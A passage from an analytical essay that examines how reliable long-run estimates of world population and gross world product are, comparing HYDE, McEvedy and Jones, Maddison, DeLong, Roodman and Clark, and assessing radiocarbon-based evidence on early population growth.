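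HYDE's bands are much wider. They are 1 percent either side of the estimate in 2000, 5 percent in 1900, 10 percent in 1800, 25 percent in 1700, 50 percent in 850 and 75 percent in 1 CE. For 10,000 BCE, the paper gives 95 percent in one place but elsewhere gives a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million people, which matches the 100 percent that Roodman reports. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based the bands partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgment. They consider values outside the bands very unlikely but attach no probability, so readers can't tell whether a band is meant as, for example, a 90 percent or a 99 percent interval.

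Some of the bands also extend to implausible or impossible populations. A margin of 100 percent below an estimate reaches zero, but the inhabited continents almost certainly held at least 10,000 people in total in 10,000 BCE. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues add a second band twice as wide, which for 1 CE would extend below zero. Errors this large are better expressed as factors, such as "half or double", than as percentages above and below the estimate. For 1800 and 1900 the bands may be too narrow, since some published totals fall outside them. The bands are most useful as a rough ranking of how far to trust the estimate for each date.

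HYDE's best estimates also differ considerably from the atlas's, even though HYDE borrows from it. For 5000 BCE, HYDE estimates 19 million people, compared with 5 million in the atlas. HYDE's compilers think that their main sources for the years before 1950, including the atlas, are probably on the low side. Klein Goldewijk (2025) has since released version 3.5, with updated population estimates, in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*.

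### Rome, the Americas and Australia

Another way to judge the figures is to look at places whose populations specialists have debated in detail. The next table shows how far apart their estimates are for three of these places. The last column gives each gap as a share of the atlas's world total for the nearest date. The bottom row uses figures for Australia's population in 1788 in place of figures for 10,000 BCE, because McEvedy and Jones assumed that the population had hardly changed between those dates.

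| Population in dispute | Low figure (millions) | High figure (millions) | High ÷ low | Gap as a share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy under Augustus | 6 | 16 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Roman Empire, all provinces | 46 | 80 | 1.7 | 20% |
| The Americas in 1492 | 12 | 151 | 13 | 33% |
| Australia in 1788 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.25% |
| Australia, same figures used for 10,000 BCE | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 | 56% |

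The gap for Italy exists because historians disagree about whether Augustus's officials counted only men. Two later counts do not settle the question, because the officials presumably used the same definition each time. Ancient History Sites' *How Many People Lived in the Roman Empire?* gives these counts as 4.23 million in 8 BCE and 4.94 million in 14 CE, both in line with the 4.06 million of 28 BCE. Lo Cascio defends the high count by arguing that, given the size of Rome's armies, the low count would put a larger share of citizens under arms than seems possible by the standards of early modern Europe. Most historians still prefer the low count. *Collections* (2023), an essay on ancient demography, considers the debate largely settled, at 4 to 5 million free people in Italy, and adds that Hin's middle reading is only modestly above the low one.

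For the world total, the provinces matter more than Italy. University of St Andrews' *How should historians represent mathematically what we know about the population* (2018) traces the estimates for the whole empire. Beloch began with 54 million in 14 CE and later raised this to 70 or 80 million because he decided he had underestimated Gaul and some other regions. Frier estimates about 46 million. Scheidel proposes a peak of 59 to 72 million in 164 CE. Replacing Frier's figure with Beloch's highest would add only 34 million people to the world total. The atlas's total for 1 CE is at least 100 million below Durand's, so most of that difference must lie outside the empire, chiefly in Asia. Maddison, who otherwise followed the atlas, tended to use higher figures for Asia at that date.

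Estimates of the population of the Americas before European contact depend on how many people died before anyone counted the survivors. In 1938 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated 8 million by working back from nineteenth-century populations without allowing for European diseases. In 1966 Henry Dobyns assumed that numbers had fallen by a factor of 20 in the first century of contact, which gives a far larger starting population. McEvedy and Jones estimated about 14 million for the two continents and rejected a figure of 30 million for Mexico alone because it would require an improbably steep decline. Guinnane notes that estimates for North America north of Mexico City once ran from 1.2 to 18 million, but later work has lowered the top of that range to 6.1 million.

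The geographer Alexander Koch and three colleagues collected the published population estimates for seven regions of the Americas, without judging their quality, and added them up in every combination. Their central figure for the Americas is 60.5 million, and half of the combinations fall between 45 and 78 million. Replacing the atlas's 14 million with 60.5 million raises the world total for 1500 by 11 percent, from 425 to about 472 million. In the atlas, world population grows by 28 percent between 1500 and 1600. With the higher American figure for 1500 and the same world total for 1600, it grows by only 16 percent, because the epidemics offset more of the growth elsewhere.

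Australia has a tiny share of the world's people but plays a surprisingly large part in the ancient figures. Radcliffe-Brown's 1930 estimate of 250,000 took too little account of disease. The economic historian Noel Butlin argued that smallpox spread ahead of the settlers, so the people they met had already survived it. Mabo Native Title describes Butlin's models of the collapse as informed speculation. It cites White and Mulvaney's estimate of 750,000, which combined archaeology in the south-east with an allowance for disease. Caldwell and Schindlmayr put the range of modern estimates at 300,000 to 1.5 million, a factor of five. Estimates have since risen further, and one group of modelers has a median of 2.5 million. Metcalfe, in *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak*, quotes the historian Ann McGrath as saying that a 2026 study of the epidemic also gives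 a "much expanded estimate".

Just over two million extra Australians would barely change the world total for 1788, which was roughly 900 million, but they would raise the atlas's total of 4 million for 10,000 BCE by more than half. McEvedy and Jones also used Australia, at about 3 people per 100 square kilometers, to check their estimate of how densely early humans lived. With 750,000 people, Australia had about 10 per 100 square kilometers, and with 2.5 million, about 33. Scaling the world total to match would raise it from 4 million to 12 million or 40 million. Neither number is a sensible estimate, since Australia in 1788 may have been far more crowded than the world at the end of the Ice Age, but the comparison with Australia no longer supports 4 million.

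### Random, shared and circular errors

The effect of these errors on a population total depends on whether they are related. If they are independent, some regional figures will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and the total is more accurate in percentage terms than the figures in it. For ten regions of equal size, each with an independent uncertainty of 50 percent, the uncertainty of the total is 50 percent divided by the square root of ten, or about 16 percent.

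Adding up more regions does not reduce an error that they all share. If the figures for ten regions are all 50 percent off in the same direction, so is the total. For the Americas, the lowest published figures for Koch's seven regions add up to about 12 million, and the highest to about 151 million. Koch's range is far narrower because a combination of estimates seldom uses the lowest figure for every region or the highest for every region. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors for Mexico and Peru are unrelated. But a historian who underestimates the death rate from smallpox in Mexico will probably underestimate it in Peru too, so the true uncertainty is likely to be wider than Koch's range.

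Estimates share errors when researchers copy one another or hold the same attitudes. What We Owe the Future suggests that worries about overpopulation, and the idea that some lands were empty before Europeans took them, may have influenced twentieth-century estimates. Because modern totals are close to correct, a shared error in the ancient ones changes the estimated growth between then and now. Growth rates would be unaffected if every total, including the modern ones, were too low by the same percentage.

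Circular errors arise when a compiler uses a theory of growth to produce a figure and a later researcher uses that figure to test a theory of growth. Biraben wrote that he and his colleagues collated the published figures for each country, considered its economic, political and medical history, and then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's 1967 estimates from A to D, where a D meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using evidence about the time and place. Most got a D, and outside China nothing before 1750 got better than a C. HYDE has a milder form of the problem. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues acknowledge doubts about their early sources but accept the data for their purpose because the resulting growth rates seem plausible. Data accepted for that reason may be good enough for mapping ancient farmland,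 but they are a poor basis for estimating growth rates.

A short calculation shows how an assumption can come back as a finding. The atlas's doubling time for world population falls from about a thousand years between 4000 and 1000 BCE to 500 years in the Iron Age. The growth rate therefore doubles, while the typical population in the later period is about four times that in the earlier one. Since the growth rate is proportional to y^B,

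4^B = 2, which gives B = 0.5

That is close to the 0.55 Roodman estimated for output. The match is partly luck, since Roodman's fit covers twelve thousand years and includes far better modern data. An estimate of the scale exponent from these ancient figures alone would depend largely on McEvedy and Jones's judgment about Iron Age population.

Circular errors do not always favor a hyperbola. Biraben complained that most authors avoid the difficulties of the ancient period by assuming more or less regular exponential growth, and figures made that way have a B of zero. The atlas's three millennia of steady doubling are an example. Figures based on any assumed curve lie closer to it than real populations would have, so like interpolated values they hide how irregular growth was. The speed-up between 1700 and 1900 is better supported, because by the end of that period the totals come largely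 from censuses.

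## How ancient output per person was estimated

To turn a population series into a GWP series, a researcher needs the average output per person at every date. Historians also call this income per person, because everything a society produces becomes somebody's income. Few people have tried to estimate it for the whole world, and What We Owe the Future found only two long-run attempts that come close to best practice. One is Angus Maddison's, which a group at the University of Groningen has maintained since his death in 2010. The other is Bradford DeLong's twelve-page paper from 1998. Both men used 1990 international dollars. Roodman took most early incomes from Maddison, so the 2047 explosion date depends partly on them.

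### Maddison's benchmark years

Maddison estimated world output only for benchmark years, the early ones being 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. As he explains in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), he started with a comparison of countries' output in 1990 and worked backwards using estimates of each country's growth. Historians have reconstructed national accounts for many countries for the period after 1820. Maddison says that the documents for earlier years are weaker and that the estimates rely more on conjecture.

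He often had to choose the growth rate for 1500 to 1820 himself. For example, he assumed that income per person in eastern Europe grew by 0.1 percent a year. When new research raised his nineteenth-century figures for the region, his figures for 1500, 1600 and 1700 rose too, even though there was no new evidence about 1500.

For the years 1 and 1000 he worked up from subsistence income. A society that he judged to be living at the minimum got $400 a person, and one that he thought was doing slightly better got slightly more. Dividing his 2003 output totals by his populations gives these averages:

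| Region | Population in 1 CE (millions) | Output per person, 1 CE | Output per person, 1000 | Output per person, 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75.0 | $450 | $450 | $550 |
| China | 59.6 | $450 | $450 | $600 |
| Rest of Asia, without Japan | 36.6 | $450 | $450 | $565 |
| Western Europe | 24.7 | $450 | $400 | $771 |
| Africa | 16.5 | $430 | $425 | $414 |
| Latin America | 5.6 | $400 | $400 | $416 |
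| Eastern Europe | 4.8 | $400 | $400 | $496 |
| Former Soviet Union | 3.9 | $400 | $400 | $499 |
| Japan | 3.0 | $400 | $425 | $500 |
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.2 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| World | 231 | $445 | $436 | $566 |

The column for 1 CE has only three regional values, $400, $430 and $450, so small movements in the world average mean very little. The average falls by about $8 over the first millennium, mostly because Maddison put western Europe back at subsistence after the fall of Rome. About two fifths of the decline occurs because the $450 regions had a smaller share of the world's population in 1000.

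Maddison later revised the early figures. The 2010 version of his database, which Roodman used, has world averages of $467 for 1 CE, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500.

### The figures for Rome and China

Nearly every estimate of Roman income goes back to Raymond Goldsmith's 1984 estimate that average income in 14 CE was 380 sesterces a year (Milanovic 2019, *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700*). Maddison kept the 380 sesterces but revised the split between workers' incomes, elite incomes and investment, and used a different population figure. He then converted the result into dollars by comparing Roman income with income in a better-known economy.

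Milanovic and two colleagues instead compared Goldsmith's average with the cost of subsistence. They priced a minimum basket of goods at 180 sesterces, which makes the average Roman income 2.11 times subsistence. If subsistence is $400, as Maddison assumed, that ratio would mean about $840 a person, nearly double the $450 in his 2003 figures for western Europe. Milanovic had earlier estimated income in the Byzantine Empire at $640 to $720 a person, in *An Estimate of Average Income and Inequality in Byzantium around Year 1000* (2004), and judged this to be about 20 percent below Rome under Augustus. Maddison put almost everyone in the year 1000 at $400 to $450.

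Rome matters to the world average because, with Frier's 46 million inhabitants, the empire had about a fifth of Maddison's world population. Every extra $100 of income per Roman therefore adds about $20 to the world figure. Lowering the estimate of Roman income by $70 per person would eliminate the decline in the world average from $467 to $453 in the first millennium, so whether the world got poorer depends on a disputed estimate for one empire.

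Maddison had more evidence for China. For over two thousand years, the imperial bureaucracy kept registers of people, cultivated land and crops to assess what it could tax. The economist Dwight Perkins had used these registers to trace output per person over the long run. Maddison also compared the share of people living in towns, reasoning that a country can feed more townspeople only if its farmers produce a surplus. In 1000, about 3 percent of Chinese people lived in towns of more than 10,000, while almost no Europeans did, since Europe had only four such towns. By 1800, the shares were 3.8 percent in China and 10.6 percent in western Europe.

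From this Maddison concluded that China was ahead in 1000, that western Europe caught up in the fourteenth century, and that by 1820 western Europeans had twice the income of the Chinese. His Chinese figure is $450 in both 1 and 1000. It rises to $600 by 1300, to reflect advances under the Song dynasty, and stays there until 1820, while the population grows from 100 million to 381 million. He called this view a hybrid of two historians' accounts: Joseph Needham's, in which technology advanced slowly, and Mark Elvin's, in which a leap under the Song was followed by stagnation. The evidence on towns and harvests supports a ranking of China and Europe, and perhaps a direction of change, but not figures as specific as $450 or $600. Other scholars have drawn quite different curves. Kang Chao estimated that Chinese grain output per person rose by half between the first and eleventh centuries and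 then declined for almost a thousand years, which Maddison thought the least plausible account.

### DeLong's backward projection

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (DeLong, 1998) used a Malthusian argument to extend Maddison's published world estimates, which then began in 1820, to the remote past. If population grows whenever income exceeds subsistence, how fast it grew should indicate how far income exceeded subsistence.

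Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War the two did move closely together. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of world income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship had always held and applied it to Kremer's population series:

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in percent per year

DeLong doesn't state the $340, but it follows from his figures for one million BCE, when population growth was practically zero. For 1 CE, population growth averaged over the neighboring intervals is 0.055 percent a year, which gives output per person of $340 + $64 = $404.

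In DeLong's figures up to 1650, population growth alone determines income. He used no data on wages, diets, towns or trade, so any mistake McEvedy and Jones made about the timing of population growth becomes a mistake about living standards. The results are sometimes strange. Their atlas gives the same world population for 1200, 1250 and 1300 and a lower one for 1400, so DeLong's income for 1300 is $331, which is less than he gives for the early humans of one million BCE.

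DeLong also published a version with constant income per person before 1500, for readers who did not accept the Malthusian argument. In that version, output before 1500 is population times a fixed number.

DeLong's preferred version also adjusts for new goods. The economist William Nordhaus had argued in 1997 that standard measures badly understate growth since 1800 because they miss the benefit of things that nobody could buy before. DeLong remarked that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on goods that existed in 1800. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending now goes on products unknown then. If a quarter of spending goes on the old kinds of goods, there are roughly four times as many kinds as before, and in some growth models real output is proportional to that number. He therefore "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth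 in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four.

The adjustment raises the growth of world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold, or from 2.1 to 2.8 percent a year. Growth rates before 1800 stay the same because DeLong divided all the earlier figures by the same number. The adjustment therefore adds acceleration to the series just when growth was already speeding up. Nordhaus's argument is a good one, since more wheat can't substitute for new goods like antibiotics. But the factor of four and the 1800 starting date are both guesses. When DeLong reprinted the paper at Equitable Growth as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that his thinking on a number of issues had changed and that it was time for an update.

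### Roodman's objections

Roodman rejected both parts of DeLong's method. He pointed out that the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800 in many places. Since he could not measure those gains, he made no adjustment for new goods in any period.

Roodman's more fundamental objection to the income formula is that DeLong estimated it from a century when the world was escaping Malthusian limits, with incomes and populations both rising, and then applied it to millennia when those limits held. He also found problems in the calculation. Some of the data points behind the $1,165 were filled in, including those for 1800, 1850 and 1875. DeLong matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. DeLong also smoothed the early growth rates by averaging three intervals at a time regardless of their length,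 so for 1 CE an interval of 13 years counts as much as one of about 200.

Maddison later published estimates for dates that DeLong had already filled in, which allowed a comparison:

| Year | DeLong, without the new-goods adjustment | Maddison (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $404 | $467 |
| 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| 1500 | $512 | $566 |

DeLong estimates that income per person rose by 22 percent in the first millennium, while Maddison estimates that it fell by 3 percent. From 1000 to 1500, DeLong estimates a rise of only 4 percent, compared with Maddison's 25 percent.

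Roodman counts this against DeLong's method. It shows that the formula fails to reproduce Maddison's figures, but those figures are largely judgments too, so the disagreement can't establish which set is wrong. It is better evidence of how little anyone knows about incomes at these dates. Switching to DeLong's series moves Roodman's explosion date by nine years.

### Roodman's own series

Roodman used Maddison's world averages as anchors for 1, 1000 and 1500 onward, and $400 for 10,000 BCE and every earlier date. Between anchors, he assumed that the logarithm of income per person moves in proportion to the logarithm of population. In other words, each doubling of population changes income by the same percentage:

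income = income at the last anchor × (population ÷ population at the last anchor)^k

The exponent k takes whatever value makes the curve meet the next anchor. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, Roodman's figures imply a k of about 0.04, so doubling the population raises income by 3 percent. From 1 to 1000, k is about −0.07, and doubling the population lowers income by 5 percent. From 1000 to 1500, k is 0.64, and doubling the population raises income by 56 percent. These changes in k come from the anchors, and nothing in economic history suggests that the effect of population on income changed in this way at those dates.

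Two rows of Roodman's data show how little income contributes over the whole period:

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| Increase | 110-fold | 1.6-fold | 171-fold |

Output doubled about 7.4 times between these dates, and population growth accounts for 6.8 of those doublings. Before 1 CE, output depends even more closely on population. With a k of 0.04, it always grows 1.04 times as fast as population, so fitting a curve to these output figures is in effect fitting one to the population figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Roodman found nearly the same scale exponent for population (0.56) as for output (0.55), but the two series share most of their data up to 1500, so the match adds little support for either estimate.

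The years from 1000 to 1500 are an exception. Population growth accounts for only about 60 percent of output growth in that period, because income per person rises by 38 percent. Part of that rise comes from comparing a revised figure with an unrevised one. Roodman raised Maddison's figure for 1500 from $566 to $625 to include newer, higher estimates for western Europe, but kept Maddison's $453 for the year 1000. Without the revision, income per person would have risen by 25 percent.

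Roodman's estimate for 1 CE also combines two sources. It multiplies Maddison's income per person by McEvedy and Jones's population of about 168 million, whereas Maddison, with higher figures for Asia, had 231 million. Roodman's GWP for 1 CE is therefore $78 billion, while Maddison's 2003 estimate was $103 billion. Over the next thousand years, Roodman's world economy grows by 53 percent and Maddison's by 14 percent. The choice of population figure affects these results far more than any dispute about Roman wages.

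Roodman admits that the interpolation goes wrong after the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century. Historians think the survivors' incomes rose because each had more land to work and labor was scarce. But Roodman's rule makes income follow population in this period, so world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. In Roodman's series for France, which draws on medieval wages and prices, including those paid for work on Chartres Cathedral, income rises by 26 percent over the same century.

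The error is small in dollars, but it removes the Malthusian response from the data. Roodman concedes that the series may understate such short-term effects.

### Clark's criticism

Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, calls all of Maddison's numbers before 1820 "fictions" in *A. Maddison*, a review of the book *Contours of the World Economy*. He traces the problem to Maddison's assumption that subsistence cost $400, which Maddison never explained. Of Maddison's 27 figures for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. By 1820, when better data exist, he has almost every society well above $400, so growth between the two dates follows from the assumption. Clark notes that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, there would have been no growth from 1 CE to 1820. The places Maddison did leave near $400 in 1820 were Nepal and places in Africa, for which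 he had no output data and had assumed incomes close to subsistence.

Clark calculates that $400 a year would buy three quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, about 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators studied by anthropologists ate a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it from meat, which costs more than bread. Clark values that food alone at $800 or more a year.

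Skeletal evidence supports the same conclusion. Men in England around 1820 averaged 168 centimeters, on an income that Maddison put at about $1,900. Stone Age Europeans averaged 169 centimeters, and the median for a range of societies from 1000 CE or earlier is 166. Indians in 1820, whose income he put at $533, averaged only 162. Height depends on disease and the kind of food as well as on income, so nobody can convert it into dollars, but these figures are hard to reconcile with an ancient world in which nearly everyone was poorer than nineteenth-century Indians.

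Clark's wage evidence is less decisive than it looks. He calculates that an unskilled worker in a society with output of $400 per person would earn the equivalent of 1.55 kilograms of bread a day, while English farm laborers in the 1440s earned 9 kilograms, nearly six times as much. But Maddison's 2003 figures imply $714 per person for the United Kingdom in 1500, which reduces the gap to a factor of a little over three. Clark also assumes 300 days of work a year. If laborers worked half as many, the gap would fall to about 1.6, which is still large for one of the best-documented economies of the time.

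The early modern figures have other oddities. Output per person grows at exactly 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1820 in Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. Italy's figure is $1,100 in 1500, 1600 and 1700, although two Italian economic historians suggest that real wages in the north and center fell by nearly half between 1500 and 1800. Clark suspects that Maddison kept the figure level because the share of Italians living in towns hardly changed.

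### The defense of Maddison's figures

Maddison had already answered the argument from wages. The best-known English series, which Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins published in the 1950s, showed builders' real wages falling by 60 percent between 1500 and 1800. Maddison objected that building workers were only 5 percent of the workforce in 1700, that the series had no wage data for 82 of those years, and that nobody knew how many days the men had worked. More than half of the workforce farmed and ate much of what it grew, so rising bread prices hurt them less. He also cited the historian Jan de Vries, who had studied lists of the belongings people left at death in England, the Netherlands and colonial America. De Vries found that from the mid-seventeenth to the late eighteenth century, nearly every generation left more and better possessions than the one before.

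These are good reasons not to treat a builder's daily wage as national income. They apply less strongly to Clark, who relies on farm laborers' wages for England and adds evidence from food and heights. They also concern Europe after 1500, so they don't support the estimates of $400 in 10,000 BCE or $450 in Han China.

Most of the other support for Maddison also concerns recent centuries. The historian Jan Luiten van Zanden compared Java with the Netherlands in the 1820s and found that income in Java was about a third of the Dutch level, which agreed with Maddison. Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that newer estimates for Java, Japan, and parts of India and China confirm a large gap between Europe and Asia by around 1800. An EH.net review of *The World Economy*, Maddison's 2001 book, called the appendix with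 the early data its main contribution. The review praised him for assembling figures where none had existed, which is a fair assessment of their value to historians.

The strongest evidence on ancient incomes comes from Lo Cascio and Malanima (2011), who estimated Roman output and compared it with that of late medieval and early modern Europe. They found about the same income per person, and concluded that Mediterranean incomes rose and fell within a narrow range from antiquity to the eve of industrialization, with no long-term increase. Because Lo Cascio also estimates a high population for Italy, his figures imply a Rome more densely populated than Maddison's and at least as prosperous.

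If income per person had no upward trend before 1820, output grew at the same rate as population. This would hardly change Roodman's growth rates for the ten millennia before 1 CE, but it would reduce output growth from 0.17 to 0.10 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and from 0.31 to 0.27 percent between 1500 and 1820. If ancient income per person was $700 instead of $400, world output would have grown about 26,000-fold by 2019 instead of 46,000-fold. The growth rate would still rise over time, because population growth sped up.

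### What the Maddison Project has revised

The Maddison Project, run by the Groningen group, has replaced many of Maddison's country figures with later research. One update added long-run estimates for the Near East and the Roman world. According to Felice, the update put Roman income at about $700 and mentioned an estimate of $600 for ancient Mesopotamia, but the dataset does not include the Mesopotamian estimate.

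The latest release, from 2023, includes separate figures for parts of the Roman Empire in 1 CE. Asterisk's *GDP* lists $1,407 for Roman Italy, $1,275 for Greece and $1,116 for Egypt, in 2011 dollars. Roodman converted Maddison's subsistence income of $400 in 1990 dollars to $658 in 2011 dollars. At that rate, the three figures are about $855, $775 and $680 in 1990 dollars, so even Egypt's is about 70 percent above subsistence.

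Roodman's data indirectly show the size of the change for western Europe in 1500. If the increase in the world average from $566 to $625 came entirely from that region, its estimated income must have risen from Maddison's $771 to about $1,220. The revisions therefore tend to make the past look richer, as Clark argued it was, at least in the places historians have been able to study.

A world average requires figures for every region, and much of the world has no new research. Roodman noted in 2020 that the project's updates did not estimate world totals, so he kept Maddison's 2010 database as the foundation of his series. World estimates for the centuries before 1820 still seem to depend on that database. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, a series for world output since 1 CE last updated in July 2026, lists it as a source alongside the project's 2023 release.

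## What radiocarbon dates and genes show about early population growth

Roodman's early output figures closely follow the population figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so evidence that tests those population figures also tests the early part of the GWP curve. Radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites and the DNA of living people are both independent of the compilers' estimates. Researchers have used both to estimate when populations grew and how fast, though neither gives a headcount.

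### From charcoal to a population curve

Plants and animals absorb radioactive carbon while alive. It decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a piece of charcoal or bone from the amount left. The share of radioactive carbon in the air has varied over time, so researchers correct for this with a calibration curve. The corrected result gives a probability for each of many calendar years.

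Researchers build a summed radiocarbon record by collecting the dates from a region, calibrating each one and adding up the probabilities for each year. If 500 samples each have a 0.2 percent chance of coming from a given year, the total for that year is 1. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so the total should rise and fall with population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly built such a record from 7,900 dates in Wyoming and Colorado for their 2016 paper, *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*.

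The score measures only relative size. If it doubles, the population has presumably doubled, but it could have gone from 10,000 to 20,000 or from one million to two million. Adding regions into a world total would require a headcount for each, which the score doesn't provide. A summed record therefore can't replace the atlas in a fit like Roodman's, though it can supply growth rates to compare with the atlas's.

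According to *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, a study of the central Andes, critics have attacked this method almost as widely as archaeologists have used it. Archaeologists keep using it because no other population proxy is as readily available for so many places and periods.

### Decay, digging and false peaks

Old samples are scarce partly because more of them have rotted or washed away. Zahid and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that Todd Surovell and four colleagues published in 2009. If a population never changed, the number of samples surviving from t years ago would be proportional to

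(t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

By this formula, samples from 6,000 years ago should be 2.4 times as common as samples from 13,000 years ago, even if the population was the same at both dates. Over those 7,000 years, the loss of older samples looks like population growth of 0.012 percent a year. Correcting for it lowered the growth rate that Zahid and colleagues measured in Wyoming and Colorado by the same amount, from 0.053 to 0.041 percent a year.

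The correction matters more for acceleration than for average growth, because the false growth it removes rises from 0.009 percent a year 13,000 years ago to 0.044 percent 1,000 years ago. The formula has the same shape as the solution of the growth equation, a shrinking bracket raised to a negative power. The uncorrected record of a population that never grew would therefore trace a perfect hyperbola, with a B of 1/1.39, or 0.72, and an explosion date around the year 4100. Any test for hyperbolic growth in these records relies heavily on the correction.

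Digging is also uneven. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, started with 17 world regions and kept the eight where they suspected the least bias. In southern Asia, for instance, they found many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, probably because of what archaeologists had chosen to study. Small samples can also mislead. One team with 267 dates from north-eastern Brazil found few from the middle of the last 12,000 years, but *Human-environment interaction during the Holocene in Eastern South America* used nearly 500 and found no marked decrease in that period.

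The calibration curve can create false peaks. Where it is steep, samples with somewhat different radiocarbon ages bunch together in a few calendar years. Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 records from smooth growth and found that spikes near 9,500 and 12,700 years ago were probably false. Many other fluctuations were too large for calibration or chance to explain. Instead of adding up probabilities, *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) uses a statistical model that treats samples as random events and estimates when their underlying rate changed.

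Even a perfectly preserved and sampled record would not track population exactly. *p3k14c a synthetic global database* (2022), which describes a collection of about 180,000 dates, notes that datable waste rises less than in proportion to population. Suppose the number of samples is proportional to population raised to a power θ below 1. Then

growth rate of the record = θ × growth rate of population

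With a θ of 0.8, true growth of 0.05 percent a year appears as 0.04 percent. A constant θ can't make steady growth appear to accelerate, because it changes the apparent scale exponent from B to B/θ, which is still 0 if B is 0.

A change in how people live distorts the record more, and no standard formula corrects for it. If farmers left twice as much datable material per person as foragers, and a region took 500 years to switch to farming, the record would overstate population growth by 0.14 percentage points a year, more than three times the growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado.

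### Growth of 0.04 percent a year

Zahid and colleagues found that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew at about the same long-run rate, 0.04 percent a year, as Europeans who were farming or starting to farm. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years. They concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate and that something common to all humans, such as global climate or biology, must have regulated it.

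Growth this slow is hard to sustain by accident. By their calculation, using death rates among modern hunter-gatherers, a population grows at 0.04 percent if women have 4.11 children on average, and twice as fast if they have 4.15. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, collected other estimates, most of which appear here beside those of Zahid and colleagues:

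| Population | Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Colorado, 13,000–6,000 years ago | Radiocarbon | 0.041% |
| North America, 13,000–800 years ago | Radiocarbon | 0.05% |
| Australia, last 5,000 years | Radiocarbon | 0.04% |
| South America, 14,000–6,000 years ago | Radiocarbon | 0 to 0.13% |
| Kuril Islands, 2,500–2,000 years ago | Radiocarbon | 0.2% |
| Bighorn Basin, Wyoming, five growth periods | Radiocarbon | 0.16 to 0.31% |
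| Dobe !Kung, southern Africa | Modern birth and death rates | 0.26% |
| Agta, Asmat, Hadza and Ache | Modern counts and estimates | 1.4 to 2% |

Measured growth rates tend to be higher over shorter periods. Modern forager populations grow fastest, but a band of 100 people growing at even 1 percent a year would number billions in under 2,000 years, so such growth cannot have lasted. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland suggest that crashes interrupted it. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Sámi numbers grew by 1 to 3 percent a year for a while and then fell sharply, sometimes after war and sometimes when game ran out.

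Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether a summed record would show swings like these. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and summed them in the usual way. The swings disappeared and only the long-run average remained. This is a serious problem for a study of family life, but it matters less for a curve fitted over ten thousand years, which relies on the average. It also means that a smooth record is not evidence of smooth growth.

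Zahid and colleagues also support their rate with a figure for the whole world, 0.043 percent a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. They calculated this figure from an earlier version of HYDE and call it completely independent. It is independent of radiocarbon, but HYDE's early totals are largely the compilers' guesses, so the agreement is only weak confirmation of their rate.

Moreover, two series can share an average and disagree completely about acceleration. The next table starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and applies steady growth of 0.04 percent a year:

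| Year | Steady growth (millions) | Atlas (millions) | HYDE 3.2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5000 BCE | 30 | 5 | 19 |
| 1 CE | 218 | 170 | 232 |
| 1000 | 326 | 265 | 323 |
| 1700 | 431 | 612 | 592 |

A population growing at a constant rate stays close to HYDE's totals until the year 1000, except in 5000 BCE, and falls clearly below them only by 1700. This match is partly luck, since a rate of 0.05 percent a year would give nearly a billion people in 1000. Still, most of the early acceleration in the atlas depends on its estimate of 5 million people in 5000 BCE, which implies growth of 0.004 percent a year before that date and 0.07 percent after it.

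The record from Wyoming and Colorado contradicts that pattern, rising about 18-fold between 11,000 and 4000 BCE. But people had only recently reached the Americas, and population may grow much faster in a newly settled region than in the world as a whole. Zahid and colleagues also fitted their curve only to the period when growth looked exponential. After 4000 BCE the Wyoming and Colorado record levels off and then declines, though the record for all of North America does not.

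### Waves of growth

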